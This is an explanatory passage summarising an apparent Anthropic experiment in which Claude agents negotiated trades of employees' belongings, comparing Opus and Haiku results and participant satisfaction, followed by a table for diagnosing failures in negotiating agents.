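Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that traded people's own belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee received a budget of 100 dollars. Their agents then negotiated for a week without asking them to approve anything. The agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

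Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals nobody carried out. In two of the four markets, each person had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. On average, for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

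People with weaker agents did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company that relies on satisfaction surveys could therefore miss a weak agent. It should write down its limits beforehand and use them to calculate its surplus share and deal rate.

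The participants were volunteers from one company, trading with colleagues, and every agent was a version of Claude. They carried out only the deals from a market where every agent was Opus, so the price comparison rests mostly on agreements that nobody had to honour. Sellers outside the company might also try to manipulate the agents, which these participants had little reason to do.

### Finding the cause of a failure

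The same symptom can have several causes, and the last column of this table gives a test that helps to separate them.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| High self-play, low cross-play | Different conventions or different welfare functions | Pair separate runs that share a welfare function. If they still fail, their conventions differ. If they succeed, the welfare functions are the problem. |
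| Frequent deals at a loss | A reward that treats a loss like walking away, as Bergemann and colleagues found, or a miscalculated limit | State the exact limit beside every offer. If the losses continue, correct the reward. |
| Repeated retaliation | False alarms, or a partner with another idea of fairness | Use a partner that follows the agent's own cooperative policy. If the retaliation stops, try one with another welfare function. |
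| One side always concedes | An agent that is too flexible, or rules that favour one role | Swap the roles. If the same agent still concedes, train an adversary against it. Otherwise, change who makes the first or last offer. |
| Cooperation that ignores the stakes | A habit, such as always paying an equal share | Set the stakes to zero, or let the partners settle the outcome early, and check whether the agent stops paying. |
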